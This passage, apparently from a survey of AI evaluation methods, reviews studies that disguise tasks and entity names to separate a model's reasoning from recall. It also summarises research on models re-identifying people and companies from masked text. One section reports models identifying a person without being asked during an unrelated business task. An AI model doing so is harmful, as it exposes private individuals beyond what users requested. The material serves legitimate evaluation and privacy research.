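| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1, the only non-reasoning model in the table, failed completely without meaningful names. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, solved almost as many disguised tasks as the conventional planner. Its reasoning was much longer on the disguised tasks, so meaningful names had reduced the amount of reasoning it needed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise treats the early conclusion that language models can't plan as out of date.

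Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning also showed that it consistently recognized four of the eight disguised domains, including Sokoban and Blocksworld, from their structure alone. Memory of those domains might have helped it, but apparently not much. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognized (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it never recognized (134, down from 141).

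### Language puzzles in a disguised spelling

Linguistics olympiads give school students puzzles about languages they don't know. The student sees some words or sentences with translations, works out the grammar and translates some more. A model that already knows Welsh can solve a Welsh puzzle without working out the grammar. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore disguises the spelling in 82 puzzles from the UK competition by consistently replacing letters with other letters.

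A careless replacement would ruin some puzzles. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The solver is supposed to notice that the vowels come in these pairs, so the disguise can replace one pair with another but must not split a pair. Experts wrote such rules by hand for every puzzle, and two olympiad medallists confirmed that a sample could still be solved by the same steps. With up to six disguises per puzzle, the benchmark has 6,995 questions and answers.

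The best models got about 59% of the original questions right. GPT-5 had the highest score on the disguised questions, at 48%. More reasoning helped a lot. o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored 13% on the disguised questions at low effort and 31% at high effort.

Khouja and colleagues also removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, to test what models could answer without it. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, in one case by producing a correct Welsh translation, but only 2% of the disguised ones. They then tested some models on five puzzles from 2025 that were not yet online, and disguising these puzzles caused a similar drop in scores. Leaked answers can't explain that drop, but knowledge of the languages can. Some of the largest drops were on puzzles in widely spoken languages, including 59 percentage points on a Japanese puzzle and 57 on an Italian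 one.

The gap has therefore closed unevenly. The best planning model solved 6% fewer tasks when they were disguised, while the best scores on the language puzzles fell by almost a fifth. The puzzle scores come from 2025 models, so newer models may well do better. The base-9 scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because a model that can run code can add in base 9 with one line of Python.

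Some recent tests still show large drops. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), average scores on four kinds of reasoning question fell by 40% to 49% when the questions were disguised. The models tested included the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. One disguise replaces numbers with planets, so Venus stands for 2 and Mars for 4. This makes the question harder for anyone, because the solver has to decode it first.

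### When the altered version is harder

A model that recites will do worse on an altered task, but so will a model that reasons if the altered task is harder. Wu and colleagues discuss this problem. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 have slightly longer answers on average. They also asked models for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

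The two sets of sums also differed in difficulty. The base-9 sums were chosen to have different answers from base 10, which happens only if at least one column reaches nine, so every one involved a carry. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none. Carrying alone can't explain GPT-4's result, though, because GPT-4 made no mistakes in base 10.

Comparing altered rules with one another gives better evidence. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9, although base 8 is no easier. It also did better in base 16, which needs six extra digits, than in base 11, which needs one. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both probably appear far more often in training text than bases 9 and 11, and this difference in frequency explains the scores much better than difficulty does.

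When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score on base-9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, so its low initial score didn't mean it was unable to add in base 9. The examples closed most of the gap with its 99.9% score in base 10, though Wu and colleagues emphasize that it still fell short.

Some tests are designed to keep the difficulty the same. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the action and property names with meaningless strings, which left the shortest solution to each problem unchanged. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model from Alibaba, solved 67.5% of the problems with all the original names and 40.0% with none. The 95% confidence intervals, 52–80% and 26–55%, overlap slightly because the sample is so small. A loss of that size is also typical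 of an older model and is weak evidence about current ones.

Even with this design, the original and altered puzzles may not be equally hard to read, because meaningless strings can be harder for a model to process. A model may split a string like "ckxovsaq" into single-letter tokens. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) found that ChatGPT reasoned better with simple labels such as "r1" than with garbled ones. Khouja and colleagues tested for this problem by making a model read the puzzles letter by letter, which did not improve its scores. But that model got less than 9% of even the original questions right, so the test is weak evidence.

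To measure how much difficulty the disguise adds for people, Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 participants to original or disguised versions of six fairly easy puzzles. The disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7 percentage points and the models' scores by 8.6 on average. Reasoning models' scores fell by 5.8 points, about as much as people's, so the unfamiliar spelling could account for their entire loss on these six puzzles. The full benchmark, where the loss was larger, includes much harder puzzles and has no human comparison.

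The alphabet dispute showed that human comparisons can mislead, because an altered task that people find no harder than the original may still contain an extra step that is hard for a model. People can find their place in a scrambled alphabet without much trouble, while GPT-4 needed code to do it reliably. An evaluator can look for such a step by testing it separately, or by giving the model a tool that performs it and seeing whether the performance gap between the original and altered tasks closes.

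### From right answers to behavior

In an altered-rule task, the evaluator can sometimes see that a model is reciting. For example, a model that answers 83 to the base-9 sum has given the base-10 answer. A behavior test offers no such sign. If a model playing Blue's adviser in the island crisis recommends a blockade, it may have weighed the situation or it may be repeating Kennedy's decision.

The narrowing gap on ability tests makes it less likely that strange behavior in an invented setting comes from misunderstanding the rules. The best recent models can usually work from stated rules even when the names give them no help, so they probably understand an invented setting if the evaluator describes it clearly. But they may still rely on their real-world expectations when the rules leave a choice open. The rules of base 9 fully determine the answer, while a scenario about two invented states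 leaves most of the decision to the model, and its priors about rising powers or nuclear crises can influence that decision without breaking any rule. A model could add perfectly in base 9 and still repeat the real commanders' moves in a Napoleonic campaign with the names changed.

The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a model that can't add in base 9 might still behave the same way whether a crisis involves real or invented countries.

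Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized Sokoban from the pattern of permitted moves after random strings had replaced every name. This result is more directly relevant because a crisis scenario in plain English gives a model at least as many clues.

Evaluators can still use altered rules in a behavior test, for example by adding a treaty to the island crisis under which the first side to mobilize forfeits the island. After checking with a simple example that the model understands who would forfeit, they could compare how often it mobilizes with and without the treaty. If the treaty makes no difference, the model is probably not acting on the rules it was given. If the model mobilizes less often with the treaty, the treaty has influenced its choice, although the model's memory of the real crisis may have too.

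## The same problem with different names

A remembered answer is still correct after the names in a problem change. Evaluators therefore have to look for recall by comparing scores on two versions of the problem that differ only in whether the names are real or invented.

### Two worlds with the same facts

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two sets of encyclopedia articles that describe the same network of facts, one with real names and one with invented names. They worked in five steps:

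1. **Sample linked facts.** Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". A program started from the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, followed links outward for 11 rounds and kept a densely connected core. It favored rarer relations, so that facts like "located in" would not crowd out the rest.
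2. **Rename the entities.** A language model received the type of each entity, such as "city", and proposed a new name that suits that type. Related names change together. Vancouver becomes Metronis, so George Vancouver, who gave the city its name, becomes Altheon Metronis. Every date moves by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them.
3. **Write the invented articles first.** A model that writes about Austria may add something it remembers about Vienna. Given only the renamed facts, it has nothing to add.
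4. **Put the real names back.** The model tagged each name with its database number and then swapped in the real name, which produced two articles with the same sentences.
5. **Delete articles that give themselves away.** GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, tried to guess the real subject of each invented article, knowing that someone had changed the names. Gu and colleagues removed every article it guessed correctly.

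Each world has 6,290 articles. In one of them the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on January 15, 1935, has become Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on January 15, 1974.

Gu and colleagues then wrote 1,200 pairs of questions, each of which requires facts from two to four articles. One asks who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan. They also set 1,000 pairs of navigation tasks, in which a model has to get from one article to another by clicking links, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds, in at most 30 steps. They call the difference in performance the knowledge advantage gap:

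KA = P<sub>R</sub> − P<sub>S</sub>

P<sub>R</sub> is the model's performance with real names, and P<sub>S</sub> is its performance on the same tasks with invented (synthetic) ones. The gap between them concerns only facts about named entities. General knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors, holds in the invented world by design, so a model's priors about types of entities still apply.

### How far documents close the gap

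For the questions, the table gives the gap first, then the scores with real and invented names in parentheses. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the words of the model's answer match the correct one. (One gap looks 0.1 too large because of rounding.)

| Model | No articles | One search | Repeated searches | Right articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 (21.6, 0.2) | 25.4 (49.8, 24.4) | 16.2 (54.3, 38.1) | −2.0 (88.1, 90.1) |
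| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 (19.4, 0.6) | 20.1 (37.3, 17.2) | 8.5 (46.8, 38.3) | −4.9 (75.4, 80.3) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 (17.1, 1.6) | 20.8 (41.0, 20.2) | 12.3 (30.7, 18.4) | −10.3 (66.4, 76.7) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 (21.6, 1.8) | 21.5 (43.5, 22.1) | 14.7 (38.3, 23.6) | −9.2 (73.6, 82.8) |

Without articles, the models could answer almost no questions about the invented world, so the new names did keep them from using what they knew about the real entities.

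A single search of the articles raised every score but widened the gap between the real and invented worlds. The search tool found about 56% of the needed articles in the real world and 45% in the invented one. It uses a language model to index the articles, and that model may also work better with names from its training data. When the search misses an article, a model can sometimes supply the missing fact from memory for a real person, but not for an invented one like Derek Veylan. Searching again after each step of reasoning narrowed the gap.

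When Gu and colleagues supplied the right articles along with some irrelevant ones, the gap reversed. The models were no worse at reasoning about invented entities, and the earlier gaps came largely from failing to find the articles. Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to memory interfering with the text, which is the distraction effect. The reversal is clearest in the two gpt-oss models, while GPT-5-mini's confidence intervals overlap. The result is also a useful check on the invented names, because if names like Yardley Raleth Quor were hard for a model to read, its scores should have fallen even with the right articles supplied.

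In the navigation tasks, the gap in success rates shrank but never disappeared. The table shows it in percentage points, again with the two rates in parentheses.

| Model | Links only | Links and article text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 31.0 (50.8, 19.8) | 21.7 (52.3, 30.6) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.5 (36.1, 15.6) | 13.5 (41.5, 28.0) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.4 (28.6, 13.2) | 9.1 (31.5, 22.4) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.7 (39.9, 16.2) | 15.3 (45.6, 30.3) |
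| Kimi K2 Instruct | 27.9 (45.3, 17.4) | 17.8 (49.4, 31.6) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27.4 (43.6, 16.2) | 16.9 (45.4, 28.5) |

A search tool can't explain this gap, because the models saw matching text in both worlds. But an article's text describes only the current page, while a model can also use its memory to guess what is behind links it hasn't opened. One model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably lead there, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini used at least one name that wasn't on the pages it had visited in 48% of its steps when it saw only links, and in 35% when it had the article text.

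The gap measures how much a model's knowledge helped with a particular task. It can grow because the model knows more, so a large gap is not a sign of weak reasoning. GPT-5-mini, for example, had the largest navigation gap of the six models and was also among the best in the invented world.

### Why use two sets of invented names

In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) renamed characters in a test of social judgment, a skill closer to what a model needs in a simulated crisis. Their questions come from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about rivalry among an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant so quickly. Everyone in the hall knows the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that the child isn't his. Depending on the question, the model has to choose what the speaker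 means, what a particular listener concludes, or whether the line is sincere, mock-polite or openly rude.

For the renaming test, Kang and colleagues took 508 questions from 170 scenes and replaced the characters' names, aliases and any titles containing names. They kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships, and left out questions that depended on a name. They did this with two separate sets of pseudonyms. The scores are the percentage of questions the models answered correctly with extended reasoning switched off.

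| Model | Original names | Set A | Set B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (base model) | 36.22 | 32.09 | 32.87 | −3.74 |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 63.39 | 64.17 | 63.98 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81 | 56.69 | 59.84 | −3.54 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91 | 58.07 | 58.27 | −9.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50 | 52.36 | 52.95 | −3.84 |

With only one set of pseudonyms, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a model did worse because the original names were missing or because of some quirk in the new ones. A pseudonym in set A might sound like a villain's, or two might be easy to confuse. Set B has different quirks, so a similar loss under both sets suggests that the missing original names are the cause. Qwen3.8-Max fits this explanation well, with two almost identical renamed scores, both nearly 10 points below the original. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.1 points with set A but only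 2.0 with set B, so the choice of pseudonyms seems to matter too for that model. Its average loss is also only about 18 questions, some of which may be due to chance. A second set can't control for anything both sets share, such as being less familiar than the names in a famous drama.

Renaming also changed the ranking. Qwen3.8-Max did best with the original names, but the far smaller, specially trained model outperformed it under both sets of pseudonyms.

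Kang and colleagues trained that small model on an expert's line-by-line commentary on the drama. It may have learned to read a scene without relying on who the characters are, and it beat the base model on six outside tests of implied meaning and sarcasm. But it trained on the same drama and cast. Kang and colleagues separated the training episodes from those in a hidden test set, whereas the renamed questions come from the public set. The model's steady score shows that it doesn't need the original names, but the dialogue stayed the same, so it could still have recognized a scene or storyline and used what it learned about the plot.

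### When a label removes part of the question

Many evaluators use blank labels instead of pseudonyms. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* tested numbered labels, which replace London with LOC-1 throughout a text and Berlin with LOC-2. The paper calls this pseudonymization, although the labels are not plausible names. It compared five older models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. Scores mostly fell by a few percentage points, but the losses varied widely between benchmarks.

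GPT-4o mini's score fell from 80% to 32% on RGB, a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, but stayed at 70% on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Questions in both contain dozens of names, and the paper found no significant correlation between the number of names and the drop in score. A more likely explanation is that the model needs MUSR's names only to tell characters apart, which numbered labels also let it do. MUSR consists of invented stories, such as murder mysteries, whose characters have no history outside the text. GPT-4o mini's score on MUSR fell to 58% when every entity of a type got the same label, such as CITY, and to 52% when every name became REDACTED.

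In some of the paper's worked examples, the labels removed information that the answer required:

- One question asks what has happened to the euro if it traded at $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today. With both prices masked, nobody can tell which is higher. The model answered that the euro had lost value.
- Another asks which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. With "Europe" masked, the question has no definite answer, and the model replied with a blank label of its own.
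- In a medical question, three of the four answer options became PROD-1, PROD-2 and PROD-3. The model picked the only option it could read. The paper scores this as correct, although the answer it lists is one of the masked options.

A fourth example is different. The question asks when a solar eclipse occurs, and after masking, the correct option reads "the Moon blocks the LOC-1 from the LOC-2". The model chose the option in which LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2. The question can still be answered, although the paper suggests that masking can make such a question impossible to answer. The Moon is still named, and a reader who guesses that the labels stand for the Earth and the Sun can find the right option without knowing which is which. Masking kept the necessary information but added the step of working out what the labels could mean, and the model failed at that step.

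Masking sometimes raised scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 70% to 78%, perhaps because the names no longer prompted false associations.

The paper also reports that stronger models lost more, and suggests that they rely more on specific names. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 percentage points on average, while Teuken-7B, the weakest model, lost 2.3. But Teuken-7B scored about zero on two benchmarks even with the original text, so its average had less room to fall.

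### Success without the facts, failure with them

An evaluator who invents the whole subject of a test may expect a model to do no better than guessing. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, about an imaginary organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The two models then wrote 488 multiple-choice questions in total, in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

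The tested models never saw the textbooks, yet they answered 63.8% of the questions correctly on average. Guessing would give 25%, and two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions.

To find out how this was possible, Griot and colleagues removed the questions and gave DeepSeek-V3 only the answer options. It still chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when it saw the questions. In its written reasoning, it used familiar exam tricks, such as choosing a highly specific option when the others were vague, or one that looked like the answer an examiner would construct. It also relied on a type-level prior that was sometimes right, assuming that Glianorexiditis, an autoimmune disease of a fictional organ, would have the same kinds of risk factors as real autoimmune diseases.

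The questions may be unusually easy for language models because language models wrote them. Griot and colleagues think such biases are unlikely to fully explain the result, partly because the physicians scored so low. But the physicians' scores don't rule out that explanation, since a model may detect patterns in another model's writing that a doctor would miss. Using two different models to write the questions helps only if their writing doesn't share these patterns.

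For a multiple-choice test about an invented subject, the score a model gets from the answer options alone is a more informative baseline than the 25% expected from random guessing. An evaluator can also ask for free-form answers. The models in SynthWorlds had to produce a name or date instead of choosing one, and without the articles they scored close to zero.

Models can also do worse when a drug's name changes, even when they know that both names mean the same drug. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in two sets of medical exam questions, for example ibuprofen with Advil. Physicians checked that the questions still made sense. On this test, called RABBITS, accuracy fell by about 4% on average, and Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet when asked directly,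 the larger models could match brand and generic names more than 97% of the time.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the questions. They searched Dolma, a public training corpus, and found overlapping text for 99% of the test questions in one set, MedQA, but only 34% in the other, MedMCQA. If memorized wording were the main cause of the drop in scores, the new names should have lowered scores more on MedQA, but they lowered them more on MedMCQA. A model may still recognize a long, memorized question after one word has changed. If so, memorization would keep the score high, and a small drop after renaming would not be evidence that the model had reasoned.

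### What an invented name still carries

Another possible cause of the RABBITS result is that a drug's brand and generic names contain different information. Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names?* (2024) explains that a generic name must include a stem that indicates what the drug does or contains. The "profen" in ibuprofen marks it as an anti-inflammatory painkiller of the same type as ketoprofen. "Advil" has no such stem, so replacing "ibuprofen" with "Advil" removes a clue from the question.

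Some models depend heavily on these clues. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, in which researchers replaced the shared part of a drug's name, the unique part or both with meaningless strings. For 12–18% of the drugs, the model's answers seemed to follow the shared part, such as "-pril" or "-olol". For another 51–59%, its answers about the real drug barely differed from its answers about a made-up one. The rarer a drug was in the training data, the more the answers appeared to depend on the shared part of the name. An evaluator who invents a drug called "zanopril" has therefore given the model a clue to the drug's class, and the model has little other information about it.

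Names of places and people give similar clues. Gu and colleagues warn against turning Tokyo into "Torioka", which still sounds Japanese. An island called San Telmo sounds Spanish, which suggests Cuba if the story is about missiles. Facts can also identify an entity. A mountain 8,848 meters high is recognizable as Everest under any name, and mentioning the element einsteinium reveals Einstein's name.

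Names invented to avoid every real-world association can introduce new ones. Gu and colleagues had a model invent names and told it not to refer to anything in the real world. It produced a town called Myrthwood, a language called Velthar and a continent called Nystoria. These names sound like they come from a fantasy novel, which probably does no harm when a model is looking up a birthplace but could make a nuclear crisis read like fiction.

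None of these studies compares numbered labels with plausible invented names on the same questions, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect. A label like Country 1 suggests no language, region or national character, but it makes the text read like an exercise or a censored document and may hide information the reader needs. An invented name keeps the text natural and can show what kind of thing it refers to, as "University of Metronis" does. In SynthWorlds, such names did not lower scores when the models had the right articles. But invented names also bring associations that an evaluator may not notice. Random strings such as "Xj92Lp" have few associations, but in the anonymization study they did no better than numbered labels and sometimes slightly worse.

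An evaluator can test a set of names for unwanted associations before using them. A model given only the names Averland and Dravia, with no scenario, might consistently pick Dravia as more likely to start a war. The evaluator can then run the full scenario twice, swapping the two names while leaving each side's forces and position unchanged. If the model treats whichever side is called Dravia as the aggressor, it is responding to the invented name.

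## Can the model tell which real case lies behind the disguise?

Even if invented names have no unwanted associations, the rest of the text can still reveal the real case. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed GPT-4o the opening of an earnings call, in which a company's managers present its results to investors. They had masked the names, numbers, places and dates, leaving sentences such as "Our adjusted EPS of number_e increased number_f% from the prior year" (EPS is earnings per share). GPT-4o correctly answered that the call was from the American furniture maker Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018.

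Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the remaining language as generic, but it contains several clues. The speaker mentions wholesale and retail backlogs, so the company makes goods and sells them through its own outlets. It calls the outlets "design centers", as Ethan Allen does. It has a contract division and has just made a large order of mostly new products. Political events somewhere disrupted production. A change in tax law raised earnings, which suggests the American tax cuts of December 2017 and therefore a call in early 2018.

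GPT-4o gave no reasons, so it isn't clear which of these clues it used. None of them proves that the company is Ethan Allen, but few companies fit them all. Masking removes names and numbers, so it leaves the phrase "design centers" in the text.

### How often GPT-4o named the company

Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated the test on calls from January 2006 to September 2023, all before GPT-4o's cutoff. The table gives the percentage of calls that GPT-4o got right.

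| Calls by | Company | Year | Quarter and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100.0 | 96.0 | 93.2 |
| Meta | 100.0 | 73.5 | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 61.6 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia | 93.5 | 50.0 | 1.6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 91.9 | 59.5 | 6.8 |
| Tesla | 85.7 | 39.3 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 85.3 | 30.7 | 4.0 |
| Large companies | 65.8 | 44.7 | 8.1 |
| Medium companies | 40.8 | 39.9 | 7.3 |
| Small companies | 30.9 | 33.3 | 5.8 |

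GPT-4o was better at naming well-known companies. It named the company in more than 85% of calls by each of the seven technology firms, but in less than a third of calls by small companies, which presumably appeared much less in its training data.

GPT-4o may have dated calls by firms other than Apple much better than the table suggests. Its scores for naming both the quarter and the year are far lower for those firms than for Apple. But if it had the right year for 73.5% of Meta's calls and picked the quarter at random, it would get both right about 18% of the time, not 2%. A likely reason for the low scores is a mismatch of labels. Companies usually hold a call in the quarter after the one they are reporting on, so a call can correctly be labelled with either quarter. Apple's financial year starts around October, so its two labels coincide.

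Shorter texts contain fewer clues. With at least ten masked headlines about one company from a single month, GPT-4o correctly named the seven technology firms 70% of the time. With a single headline about one of the largest companies, it was right 7.5% of the time. Always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time, so GPT-4o may have done little more than guess a famous name, although Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that its rate is more than five times that of random guessing.

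A model can also name a company without remembering the events in the text. GPT-4o identified the company behind 28.6% of the monthly groups of headlines published after its training cutoff, compared with 21.1% of those published before it. The model had not read about the later events, so it must have inferred the company from the kind of news that company makes. A model might likewise realize that Red is the Soviet Union without knowing which crisis it is reading about. It would then have expectations about Soviet behavior but no memory of how the crisis ended. An evaluator should check whether the model recognizes the episode as well as the countries.

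### Stronger masking and stronger models

Wu and colleagues compared two ways of masking earnings calls. One uses a small language-processing program to replace names, numbers and dates with numbered labels. This replaced about 19% of the text, yet GPT-4o-mini could still identify the company in 66.88% of calls, though it identified the date in only 6.03%.

The other method is entity neutering, the cycle of masking and rewriting mentioned earlier. With GPT-4o-mini doing the masking, each round works as follows:

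1. The model replaces identifying details with labels.
2. A separate model tries to name the company and the date. If it gets neither, the text is finished.
3. If it gets either one, the masking model paraphrases the text. "SEC", for example, becomes "the regulatory body".
4. The separate model tries again. If it still succeeds, a new round begins with more aggressive masking, up to a maximum of three rounds.

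After entity neutering, GPT-4o-mini could name the company in only 9.04% of calls and the date in 2.81%. The procedure can remove telltale phrases like "design centers", which a program that looks only for names would leave in. But it stops as soon as the guessing model fails, which guarantees part of the improvement. A text may therefore pass while still containing clues that the model missed.

A stronger model might identify many more of the companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also used entity neutering, and GPT-4o still named 30.9% of the small companies and 65.8% of the large ones. It saw only the opening statement of each call, whereas Wu and colleagues used whole transcripts. The two studies cover different companies and dates, so the comparison is rough. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a disguise that works on GPT-4o-mini will work on the model under test.

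Replacing names with other real names leaves many texts recognizable too. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* masked the company and executive names in earnings calls from 35 information-sector companies and swapped the remaining organization and product names between similar passages from different calls. On the changed passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at naming the company fell from 93.4% to 60.2%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.8% to 56.4%.

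Some of the new errors show that swapped names can lead a model to identify the wrong company. After a swap between passages from Cadence and Synopsys, two rivals in chip-design software, both models attributed each passage to the other company. The equivalent in a crisis scenario would be a disguise that hides the Cuban crisis but leads the model to identify it as the Berlin crisis.

The paper also gives the example of a masked call by the chipmaker AMD that mentions a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Each detail could fit many companies, but the three together point to AMD. According to the paper, most human analysts would probably miss this, but many language models would not.

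### Combining weak clues

Newer models have become good at this kind of matching. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known privacy attack on movie ratings that Netflix had published without names. They gave a model two of a person's ratings, with the dates and some of the scores slightly altered, and asked it to find the person among 1,000 anonymous rating histories. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time. The original attack, which used a hand-designed matching algorithm, succeeded 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% with a looser setting for dates. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, and its results varied a lot between samples. Given four ratings, both models succeeded about 95% of the time or more.

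This experiment shows that a model can combine details that mean little individually. It doesn't test memory, because the models were given the rating histories.

Ko and colleagues also found that models sometimes identify people without being asked to. They gave the models two tables of ten records each, with exactly one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. These tasks required the models to use both tables, and a crisis scenario has no such requirement. But a model that identifies a person while answering a question about spending might also identify the real crisis while advising Blue.

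### Court rulings, biographies and interviews

Fame also makes a large difference outside finance. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested models on 7,673 anonymized rulings by Switzerland's highest court. Together, two small models trained on legal text identified one person. GPT-4, tested on only the 50 most promising rulings, kept replying that the person was not in the text.

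GPT-4 did far better with Wikipedia biographies. It read the first 1,000 characters with the person's name masked, and at least one of its five guesses was right for 71% of the biographies. The scoring was generous because a guess counted if any part of the name matched, so "Max Orwell" would be correct for George Orwell. GPT-3.5 scored 52% by the same measure. Larger models generally did better, and scores rose with the length of the text up to about 2,000 characters.

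The court rulings still contained clues to people's identities. Nyffenegger and colleagues had identified the people in seven rulings by searching newspapers. When they gave GPT-4 these rulings along with relevant news articles, it identified five of the seven. The models' earlier failures therefore came at least partly from gaps in what they knew or could recall.

These are old models, and current ones recognize people much less famous than a typical subject of a Wikipedia biography. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 fictional interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Without web search, three recent open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) named 15% to 28% of these people. GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, named 2.8%.

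Wen and Li then tried several disguises on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model setups had already identified the person. The table gives the percentage of people identified.

| Disguise | Average of 12 setups | Kimi K3 with search | GPT-4.1 Mini with search | GPT-4.1 Mini without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1 | 97.2 | 42.0 | 11.2 |
| Names and similar details masked | 62.0 | 85.3 | 26.6 | 5.6 |
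| Masked and paraphrased | 45.9 | 65.0 | 18.9 | 4.9 |
| Plausible false details substituted | 34.2 | 56.6 | 15.4 | 5.6 |

After masking, at least one setup could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The results overstate the risk for most disguised scenarios, because all but one of the setups could search the web, but they are more useful for comparing disguises. False details worked best on average, though several reasoning models flagged them as inconsistent, attributed them to transcription errors and still gave the right name. If an evaluator moves the missiles from an island to a peninsula, a model may likewise treat the change as an error and still identify the real case.

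### When the model names nothing

A model that fails to name a case may still have access to its memory of it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argued this in principle, and a comparison by Nyffenegger and colleagues provides some practical evidence. They tested models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Both versions of each model had learned from the same original text, but the tuned versions named many more people. The untuned versions had often failed to do the task, regardless of what they had learned.

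A model may also find a name without reporting it. When Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the name had already appeared in the model's search results, which an evaluator who read only the final answers would have missed.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues looked for memory in embeddings, which don't require the model to answer questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The researchers computed embeddings of unfinished sentences such as "In Q4 2020, the earliest estimate of the US GDP growth rate was". For each economic series, they fitted a statistical model to the embeddings and true values from the previous five years, then used it to predict the next value.

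The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with actual inflation and 0.93 with actual unemployment, compared with 0.33 and 0.39 for a simple average of the previous five years. For GDP growth, the embeddings had no predictive value, with a correlation of −0.11. Sentences containing only the date worked almost as well as those that also named the series. Shuffling the embeddings removed the advantage. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the embeddings contain learned associations between dates and economic conditions.

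A simpler explanation could also account for much of the result. Inflation and unemployment usually change little from month to month, and sentences about neighboring months probably have similar embeddings. The statistical model could predict well by staying close to the most recent values, which a five-year average can't do. This might also explain why the model failed on GDP growth, which is less steady. Comparing the predictions with last month's figure would be a better test. The sentences also gave real dates, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about disguised text.

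Researchers can look for an unnamed entity more directly in a model's internal states. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where Mozart was born may identify Austria, which the question never mentions, before answering "Vienna". *Before the Word* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments on questions like this. Models process text in a series of layers, and in one experiment they identified the unstated entity in early layers and used it to find the answer in much later ones. Copying an internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Another study found that models can hold more factual knowledge internally than they express.

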